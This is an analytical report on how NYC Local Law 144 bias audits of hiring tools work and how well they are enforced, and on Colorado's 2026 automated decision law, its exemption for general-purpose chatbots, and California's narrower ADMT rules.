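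The employer must then publish a summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The city keeps no central register, so anyone comparing employers must search their websites one by one.

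The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. It can put the notice on its website, in the job advert, or in a letter or email. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The employer must also publish what data it collects for the tool, where the data come from and how long it keeps them, and answer written requests for this information within 30 days.

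The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if one is available, but the rules specify that employers don't have to offer one. DLA Piper therefore overstates what applicants get when it describes a right to "opt out" by requesting an alternative. Other laws may still require adjustments for a disabled applicant, but everyone else may have no sure way to avoid the tool except by not applying.

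Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advert or per applicant. The paper puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, for one violation a day at the top rate. If the city counted each of 300 applicants separately, an employer could owe up to $450,000 for a single day. Only employers and employment agencies can be fined, because the law places no duties on vendors. Rejected applicants can complain to the city but, according to the paper, the law gives them no right to sue.

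### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the group that did best. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the formulas are:

- Selection rate = number of people selected in the group ÷ number of applicants in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

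For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of all applicants, which half of them score at or below:

- Scoring rate = number of people in the group who score above the median ÷ number of applicants in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest scoring rate of any group

The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The department's rules include an example of a tool that screens CVs:

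| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
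| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

For Black applicants, the selection rate is 170 ÷ 390, or 43.6%. White applicants have the highest rate, 412 ÷ 797, or 51.7%. Dividing 43.6 by 51.7 gives an impact ratio of 0.84.

US employers usually compare these figures with the four-fifths guideline. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb, so a ratio above or below 0.8 does not by itself establish whether discrimination occurred. Every group in the table has a ratio above 0.8.

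The Hispanic row contains a mistake, however. In the department's breakdown by both race and sex, the tool selected 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women. That adds up to 172 out of 395, but the row lists 204 out of 408. The 13 extra applicants can't account for 32 extra selections. With the figures from the breakdown, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants falls from 0.97 to 0.84. A similar error in a real audit would be easy to miss because applicants see only the summary.

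### How small groups and missing data distort the results

In the department's CV example, only Native American women have a ratio below four-fifths. The tool selected 7 of 17 of them, giving a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. With so few people, the auditor can't tell whether the low ratio is due to bias or chance.

The rules therefore let auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate. In the example, an auditor could omit the ratio for the 41 Native American applicants. This avoids unreliable figures, but the smallest minorities may never have an impact ratio reported. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

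A small group can also distort everyone else's results if it happens to do best. In the department's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median. If the fourth had also scored above it, the group's scoring rate would have risen from 75% to 100%, and the ratio for white men would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.35 with no change in their own scores. The auditor would have to include the group because its four members make up more than 2% of the applicants.

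Missing data are a bigger problem. The CV tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex the employer didn't know, and the auditor left them out. If 50 of them were Black and the tool selected ten of those 50, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 180 ÷ 440, or 41%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.79.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. They then calculated how low each group's impact ratio could be if everyone with missing data belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them all. Under this assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes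 as the others, the share fell to 28%.

The scoring formula has a separate flaw, because few employers invite everyone who scores above the median. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, 16 men and 4 women, it selects women at a quarter of the men's rate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also measure differences at other points in the range of scores, including the cutoffs employers use.

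### Why a tool can't fail the audit

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In the "culture fit" example, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, far below four-fifths. The employer has to publish this figure, but it does not have to fix the tool or stop using it. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the audit as evidence.

One reasonable argument against a pass mark is that a ratio below 0.8 can have a lawful explanation, such as a required licence that fewer people in one group hold. Another is that a pass mark would make the choice of data even more important, since one person's result can move a small group's ratio above or below it.

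Because the law sets no pass mark, employers have an incentive to hide poor audit results. An employer that hides a poor result risks a city fine, which is much less expensive than the discrimination lawsuit it risks by publishing. Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio, even a somewhat arbitrary one. They also note that no safe harbour protects employers from liability for the results they publish.

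The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. A tool could reject nearly everyone over 50 and still have excellent published results, as long as it rejected older men and women of every race equally often. An applicant with a speech impairment couldn't learn from the audit whether a video-interview tool marks down unusual speech. Age and disability can be harder to test because employers may not have the data, but applicants might reasonably assume that a "bias audit" covers both.

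### How many employers publish audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Including two audits that employers supplied afterwards, Wright and colleagues counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had audit reports and 12 had notices.

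These numbers are very low, but they don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided it doesn't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. It might also have sent its notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for the jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

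The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Still, the students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average while looking for a notice or an audit, and often found nothing. An untrained applicant with other jobs to apply for is unlikely to do better.

The published figures are likely to make hiring tools look fairer than they are, because employers with good results are probably more willing to publish them. Only 9 of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues estimated that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues' archive search found that one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8.

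Gerchick and colleagues studied a larger collection of audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This looks worse than the previous finding, but the two are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if any of them is below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also found audits from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue.

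Some published audits reveal very little about the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data, including one in which the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results didn't reflect the tool's behavior. In reports that pooled data from several employers, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the report.

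Auditors had trouble getting reliable data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Some described vendors that resisted sharing data, and others had to work around non-disclosure agreements. Auditors also reported that people in the field guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women. Another interviewee said that a dishonest auditor could easily pick the records that gave the best results.

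Most of the auditors supported the aim of the law, and some said it had made clients examine their tools for the first time. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Nobody can tell from these effects whether hiring in the city has become fairer.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, concluded that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the findings. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's summary matches their account on the main points.

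The Comptroller's staff examined the period from July 2023 to June 2025. They interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline. Three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Since the department relies mainly on complaints to find violations, the small number it received is weak evidence of how many employers comply.

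The Comptroller's staff also checked the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, but the staff found at least 17 possible violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and how companies had published the results. These violations are unproven, and the figure does not count companies. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

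Even a perfect review of those 32 companies would have missed the most serious cases, the companies that used a tool and published nothing. The department took the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, check that companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

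Those refusals weaken the reply considerably. The department can't know that non-compliance is rare if it mostly waits for complaints, and applicants can hardly complain about a tool they have never heard of. The Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely uses it, although Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no proactive investigative powers.

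New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study counts how many employers use such tools, it could supply the figure that researchers have lacked since 2023 and need to calculate a compliance rate.

### Can anyone audit a general-purpose assistant?

A recruiter who pastes CVs into an AI assistant and relies on its answer alone has probably broken Local Law 144 if the job is in New York City. The law requires a bias audit of the tool within the past year and notice to candidates at least ten business days before its use. To comply, her employer would first have to work out what the auditor should test.

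A specialised hiring tool usually applies much the same method to every applicant. An AI assistant's results also depend on what the recruiter asks for. One recruiter might ask for "the best three", another for people who would fit into a young team, and a third might paste in the job description and ask for marks out of a hundred. An auditor who tested only the first request would learn little about the second, which could easily lead to age discrimination. The city's rules don't specify whether these requests count as one tool or three.

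Historical data would be hard to assemble. The employer may know who got an interview and, from separate forms, some applicants' race and sex. But the requests and rankings are in each recruiter's chat history, possibly in a personal account. The developer may have the chats but doesn't know who got an interview, and CVs rarely state race. Someone would have to match these records for thousands of applicants, and neither the employer nor the developer currently has much reason to do it.

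The impact ratio from a single request can't show whether an assistant is biased. If five men and five women apply and the assistant picks three people, the most even split possible is two to one. The selection rates are then 40% and 20%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5, so even a perfectly fair assistant would always fall below four-fifths.

Pooling many requests solves the problem of small samples but can hide bias. Suppose one recruiter's wording leads the assistant to select 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, while another's leads it to select 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.67. Together they have selected 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so the audit would show a pooled ratio of 1.00 and no bias.

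Test data are more promising. An employer could write one standard request, forbid recruiters to change it, and have an auditor run it on several thousand CVs from people whose race and sex are known. This is easier in one respect than auditing specialised software, because anyone with an account can send CVs to an assistant without a vendor's cooperation. The auditor should also repeat the test, since the same request can produce different rankings. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so an auditor would have considerable freedom to design such a test.

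The employer would have turned the assistant into close to a specialised hiring tool, and the audit would be valid only for the standard request. A recruiter who added "preferably someone with recent experience" would be using an untested version, and the new wording could count against parents returning to work. The employer would also depend on the developer, which might replace the model a month after the audit. The rules require a new audit every year but don't specify whether a new model invalidates the old one, so the employer could argue that it may keep relying on results from a model its recruiters no longer use.

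## Colorado's law on automated decisions and its exemption for chatbots

From January 1, 2027, a Colorado business that uses AI to help choose among applicants must tell them so beforehand and explain the AI's role to anyone it turns down. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, covers credit and housing as well as hiring, but it doesn't require the bias tests that New York City demands of employers. It also exempts some chatbots, and the wording of that exemption may determine whether a recruiter who pastes ten CVs into an AI assistant has to give applicants any notice or explanation.

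### How Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, on May 17, 2024. It required businesses to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an AI system treats or affects people of, for example, different races, sexes or ages. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Passes Groundbreaking AI Bill*, certain deployers had to run a written risk-management programme, assess the impact of their systems every year, and tell the attorney general if they found that a system was discriminating. Developers had to help with the assessments.

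The Act never took effect. It was due to start on February 1, 2026, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), passed in a special session, postponed it to June 30, 2026. In December 2025, President Trump criticised the Act in an executive order that also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026, xAI sued to stop the Act, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Polis signed the Act's replacement on May 14.

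The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the new law as decidedly narrower. The law drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes, and focuses on telling people about automated decisions that went against them.

Applicants lost a safeguard when the requirement for yearly assessments was dropped. Suppose a CV-ranking tool marks down career gaps and so rejects more women than men. An employer that assessed the tool every year might have noticed. Under the new law, each rejected woman can learn that the tool was used in rejecting her, but no one has to compare results across applicants. Discrimination law still applies to the employer, but a woman who sues under it would have to find the pattern herself.

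### Which tools and decisions the law covers

The Colorado General Assembly defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Duties apply to the use of a "covered ADMT", which is an ADMT that someone uses to materially influence a consequential decision. To count as material influence, the output must be more than a negligible factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

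The duties therefore depend on how the business uses the tool, whatever its maker sold it for. An assistant used both to write a job advert and to rank the applicants is a covered ADMT only when it ranks them. Having a person make the final decision does not exempt the tool. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the law has no general exception for human review, and that an output will usually matter to the decision, since otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool.

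The law's listed fields include the lease or purchase of any home in Colorado, so it covers private tenancies, unlike the EU's high-risk class. It sets no minimum business size, so a landlord who lets out a single flat probably has the same duties as a large agency. Freelancers are less protected than in the EU because the employment entry covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. This excludes a website that ranks self-employed plumbers for customers.

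The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, told state and local governments that the Act doesn't apply to them but encouraged them to comply voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). A family turned away by a city's housing office may therefore get less information than one refused by a private landlord.

The General Assembly excluded tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for a person doing administrative work. Summaries of applicants are exempt only if they contain no inference that materially influences the outcome, and the Department's August draft rules defined an inference as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" the technology produces. Under that definition, a summary that calls an applicant "a job-hopper" contains an inference, while one that only lists her three previous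 jobs does not.

### What applicants receive

Before using a covered ADMT, the deployer must give applicants a clear notice that it has used or will use one, with instructions for finding out more. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside the application form, is enough. Such a link takes almost no effort to add, and applicants may well ignore it.

The later disclosure is more useful. If the decision goes against an applicant, the deployer has 30 days to give her a plain-language description of the decision and the ADMT's role in it, and to explain her rights. The Department's interim draft rules, published on October 6, 2026, set further deadlines.

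| Step | Deadline | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the business uses ADMT | Before use | Statute |
| Description of the decision, the ADMT's role and the applicant's rights | 30 days after the decision | Statute |
| Name, version and developer of the ADMT, and the kinds and sources of data used | 15 days after she asks | October draft |
| Response to a request for her data or a correction | 45 days | October draft |
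| Human review and a reply, if commercially reasonable | 45 days, with an acknowledgement within 10 | October draft |

These steps could help the applicant whose dates the assistant misread. If she requests her data and finds the mistake, she can have it corrected because it is a factual error. She can't demand a correction of the resulting score, because the statute exempts opinions, predictions and scores. To benefit from the corrected dates, she needs someone to reconsider the decision.

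The statute defines "meaningful human review" much more precisely than OpenAI or Anthropic does. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the review, consider the relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. A manager who reads the assistant's reasons but not the CV doesn't meet this definition. Under the October draft, the manager also couldn't hand the review to another ADMT.

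But the deployer has to provide this review only after an adverse outcome, on request, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado doesn't require a person to look at an application before software rejects it. An employer could let an AI agent reject 300 applicants overnight and still comply with the state's law if it sent the notices and answered the requests. OpenAI's usage policy would forbid this.

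Many requests for review will also come too late. If an employer told an applicant about the ranking on day 29 and then took 45 days to review it, someone else may have held the job for a month. Under the October draft, the deployer could weigh the cost of a review and whether the decision was reversible. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as shelter. That presumption might help a family with nowhere else to live, but probably not someone turned down for one of several flats she applied for.

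Under the final rules, a company that declines a review as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules also treat loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, so borrowers keep these rights after they get the loan.

Employers who rely on a general-purpose assistant may struggle most with the explanation. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), a deployer would not have complied with the August draft if it couldn't explain how the ADMT had influenced the decision or used the applicant's data. A recruiter can easily say that she invited the three people an assistant ranked highest, but she can't reliably say why it ranked someone seventh.

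### Two tests for material influence

Nearly every duty under the statute depends on whether the output materially influenced the decision, and the statute leaves the attorney general to clarify what "materially influenced" means. In August, the Colorado Department of Law offered two standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public which to adopt.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
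|---|---|---|
| An output is negligible if | It had only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact | It was not a substantial factor |
| If other factors counted for more | The output may still count | The output may be negligible if they counted for significantly more |
| Evidence that helps the business | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it | The decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information, with the knowledge and authority to decide on it |

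Both standards presumed that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person had materially influenced a decision if the decision agreed with it and the decision-maker had reviewed it or used it to screen what she looked at. The business could rebut this presumption by showing that the output had not materially influenced the decision.

Suppose an employer weights a tool's score at 20% and an interview at 80%. The employer would have duties under Standard 1, because 20% is more than a trivial part of the decision. Under Standard 2, it could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role. New York City wouldn't require an audit, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview.

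The harder case is the recruiter who looks at the assistant's ranking, reads all ten CVs carefully, and then invites the ranking's top three. Under Standard 2, her careful reading would probably rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, she would need to have recorded her own choice before she saw the ranking, or to find other persuasive evidence that she decided independently. Standard 1 is stricter for a good reason, since she may not know herself whether the ranking influenced how she read the CVs. It is also easy to satisfy, because she could write down three names before opening the ranking.

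The Department published its revised draft on October 6, after more than sixty comments, having promised it by September 23. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) judged the new test closer to California's, which depends on real human involvement. The draft kept the presumption, but businesses could rebut it by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had independently analysed substantial primary evidence or had reached a different outcome. It counted against a business if it instructed staff internally to treat the output as authoritative, or if the tool processed data that no person could reasonably review. The latter is much more likely to apply to an employer with 5,000 CVs than to one with ten.

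National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes one of the draft's examples, in which a tool that scores candidates for promotion was presumed to influence the decision even if the manager interviewed all of them and reviewed their files. The Department also treated a list from "strongest" to "weakest" as a ranking, even without numbers.

The Department held its hearing on October 26 and adopted the rules on November 19. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) summarises the adopted test. A tool may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews its output, if someone uses the output to filter or narrow the information considered, or if the output decides the matter without meaningful human involvement. The firm's example of likely influence is someone who receives several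 hundred applications and interviews mainly the highest-ranked applicants. A recruiter who opens only the top 20 of 300 files should therefore assume she owes a disclosure to each of the other 280 applicants she rejects.

### What businesses and consumer groups wanted

Business groups thought the threshold for triggering the Act was too low. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, complained that "non-de minimis" was a significantly lower threshold than California's. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools don't trigger the Act if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote that the US Chamber of Commerce also wanted a narrower presumption.

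When a recruiter and a tool choose the same applicant, their agreement doesn't prove that the tool influenced the recruiter. If one of ten applicants is plainly the best, a competent recruiter and a competent tool will both choose her. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at the hearing urged the Department to look at actual reliance for this reason, while others supported the presumption.

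The presumption is still defensible because only the employer has the evidence. A recruiter knows whether she read the CVs and can keep a note of it. The applicant can't prove reliance without the disclosure, which she would get only if reliance were already established. A wrong presumption also puts a fairly small burden on the employer, who has to send an explanation and perhaps look at an application again but doesn't have to hire anyone.

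CCIA's proposal would have removed most of the law's effect on hiring. Almost every employer can say that a manager had full authority to decide, even if that manager approved forty recommendations in ten minutes.

Businesses had a stronger case on timing. The statute required the rules by January 1, 2027, the same day the duties start, and the Department adopted them only six weeks before. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication, or staged dates, and an estimate of compliance costs. Lenders feared that Colorado's notices would duplicate or contradict those that federal credit law already requires. The statute reduces the duplication by letting a creditor use one notice for both purposes if it also meets Colorado's requirements, but the creditor has to work out whether the notice meets them.

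By contrast, consumer groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. The attorney general can specify in the rules what an explanation contains and who may review a decision. But he would have a hard time using them to impose a general duty to test for discrimination, because legislators had just deleted that duty from the statute.

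### Are ChatGPT and Claude exempt?

The statute excludes from the definition of ADMT any technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give them information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. The exclusion applies only if the technology meets two conditions:

- Nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision.
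- It is subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits the use of generated content in a consequential decision.

The exemption is easy to apply to a bank's website chatbot. For example, a customer asks which mortgage would suit her, the chatbot suggests a smaller loan than she had in mind, and she never applies for the larger one. The bank didn't intend the chatbot to make decisions, and if its terms prohibit using it that way, the bank owes her no disclosure.

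The usage policies of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude make it doubtful that they are exempt too, even though they chat with the public and were not built for screening. The analysis that follows is an inference from the statute and those policies, because the law has not yet taken effect and no court has applied the exemption.

| Terms | What they prohibit | Do they meet the policy condition? |
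|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy | High-stakes automation without human review | No, since it permits reviewed use |
| OpenAI's terms for individual accounts | Using output about a person for credit, job or housing decisions | Probably |
| Anthropic's usage policy | High-risk recommendations without review and notice | No, since it permits them with both |
| Google's prohibited use policy | Certain harmful automated decisions without human supervision | No, since it permits supervised use |
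| xAI's acceptable use policy | High-stakes automated decisions | Unclear, since a person may choose from a ranking |

The General Assembly asked for a policy that prohibits the use of generated content "in a consequential decision", and a decision is consequential under the statute whether or not a person reviews it. A policy that allows this use under certain conditions doesn't prohibit it. A developer could argue that a partial ban is enough because the statute doesn't say "in any consequential decision", but on that reading a policy that banned only illegal decisions would also qualify, and the exemption's condition would hardly restrict anyone.

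Because OpenAI has two sets of terms, applicants could lose their rights if the recruiter uses an account she isn't supposed to use for hiring. If she uses a personal account, she breaks OpenAI's stricter terms for individuals, but those terms may also make the technology exempt. If she uses her employer's ChatGPT Enterprise account, the usage policy applies, the exemption doesn't, and the applicants should get their notices.

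#### "Communicates with consumers"

The exemption covers technology that communicates with consumers. In the ten-CV case, the applicants are consumers under the statute, but the assistant communicates only with a recruiter. On this reading, the exemption covers only chatbots that communicate with the people affected by the decision.

An employer could make two arguments. The first is that a recruiter counts as a "consumer" because the definition includes employees. This argument is weak, because the statute uses the word for people whose own opportunities are at stake, and a recruiter choosing among applicants is deciding about other people's. It also wouldn't help a landlord who lets out a flat himself, because he isn't an employee and is running a business when he picks a tenant.

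The employer's better argument is that the exemption describes a technology rather than a single conversation. ChatGPT communicates with millions of consumers every day, and it is the same technology when a recruiter uses it. The exemption's wording allows this reading, so the employer would probably meet the requirement about consumers, though it would still have to meet the two conditions.

#### Whose intention counts

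The condition on intended use may settle the personal-account problem. It depends on whether "a person" intended the technology for a consequential decision, and that person need not be the developer. Elsewhere in the Act, the General Assembly wrote "by the developer" when it meant only the developer's intentions. A recruiter who opens ChatGPT to choose three applicants is a person who intends to use it in a consequential decision. So is an employer who writes standing instructions for ranking CVs, and that employer has also configured the technology.

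If her intention counts, the exemption doesn't cover nearly anyone who deliberately asks an assistant to choose among applicants, whatever the assistant's terms say. It would still cover the bank's mortgage chatbot and other chatbots that might affect someone's access to a loan or a flat without anyone planning it.

An exemption that depended only on the developer's intention would be hard to defend. A developer could put its assistant outside the Act by banning consequential uses in its terms, and the Act doesn't require it to enforce the ban. An employer who ignored the ban would have no duties to applicants under the Act, whereas one who bought dedicated screening software would have to notify them, explain its decisions and offer a review. The EU avoids this by treating an employer who repurposes an assistant as its provider. Colorado has no such rule, so if the exemption applies, neither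 the developer nor the employer has these duties.

Employers are safest treating any assistant they use to choose people as covered by the Act. Barnes & Thornburg name ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot among the tools that make it hard to tell which decisions it covers, and advise employers to find out which public AI platforms their recruiters use. CCIA's request for a special presumption also suggests that the industry didn't expect the exemption to protect general-purpose tools in hiring.

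AI developers have less at stake than employers. Even for a covered ADMT, a developer must supply documentation and notices of updates only if the system was marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed to influence such decisions. OpenAI could argue that a general subscription doesn't meet this test. Anthropic has a weaker argument because its contract terms expressly allow customers to rank candidates under certain conditions.

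### California's narrower trigger

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology also take effect on January 1, 2027, but they apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means making a significant decision without human involvement, and that a manager who approves the output without analysing anything else doesn't count as involved.

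The recruiter who sees the ranking and then reads all ten CVs therefore has no duties under the California rules, but in Colorado she has to rebut a presumption. If she reads only the ranking, both states' rules can apply.

The California rules do not apply to many small firms and landlords. They cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A landlord with one flat could use software to reject applicants in Los Angeles without giving any of these notices, but could not do so in Denver.

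Applicants covered by the California rules have more rights than those in Colorado. The notice before use must describe how the technology works, what kinds of personal information affect the output, what role people play in the decision, and how the business would decide without the technology. Applicants can ask afterwards for the output and the parameters behind it. The business must also let them opt out of the ADMT or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. However, an employer doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many sellers of hiring software will say their products qualify for this exception.

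Companies can avoid the California duties by involving a person properly, which gives them a useful incentive to do so. But applicants can't see whether a person was properly involved. An employer that wrongly believes its managers analyse the output will send no notice, so applicants will have no reason to question how it decided. Colorado's lower threshold gives applicants something to ask about even when the employer is confident that a person decided.

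### Fault, enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Nobody can sue under SB 26-189 itself, but an applicant who believes that a covered ADMT led to discrimination can use Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. The Act then requires the court to allocate fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. Suppose a start-up sells a ranking tool that marks down women with career gaps, and an employer sets it to reject the bottom half of the list without checking anyone. Both would bear some of the fault, and the court would decide how much.

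The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or contracted for. If OpenAI's terms forbid the recruiter from using ChatGPT to choose applicants, OpenAI has a strong defence, and her employer has to answer the claim.

The Act also voids contracts that make one party pay for the other's own discriminatory use of ADMT. A start-up that sells the ranking tool can't make the employer cover the start-up's share of the fault. But this rule doesn't apply if the developer neither intended nor contracted for the use and has met its documentation duties. So the clause in OpenAI's individual terms that makes businesses cover its costs would probably remain valid for the recruiter's personal account.

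Only the attorney general can enforce the requirements for notices, explanations and reviews. Violations fall under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 each. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. An employer that sent no explanations could therefore avoid a penalty by sending them within the 60 days, after the jobs had been filled.

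The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post, or two days a week. The law covers every private employer, lender and landlord in the state that uses AI in this way. The Department has other staff, but it will probably depend on complaints, as New York City's regulator does. Applicants in Colorado are better placed to complain than those in New York City, if businesses send the notices. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has filed and how many businesses it has given time to comply.

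He has also said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this statement isn't binding and that the phrase is undefined, and wanted the policy written into the rules.

The attorney general can't enforce the Act yet because the federal court in Colorado, in xAI v. Weiser, ordered him to wait until 14 days after it rules on a motion from xAI to block the law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to file the motion, so the deadline would be December 17 if the period runs from November 19. xAI might also need to amend its complaint, since it sued over the 2024 Act. As of November 27, the law firm thought xAI might not file the motion at all.

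Congress could override Colorado's law with a federal statute, but Barnes & Thornburg noted on December 1 that workplace AI still had no uniform federal framework. President Trump's executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the safety accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) contrasts the accord with Colorado's enforceable duties on particular decisions.

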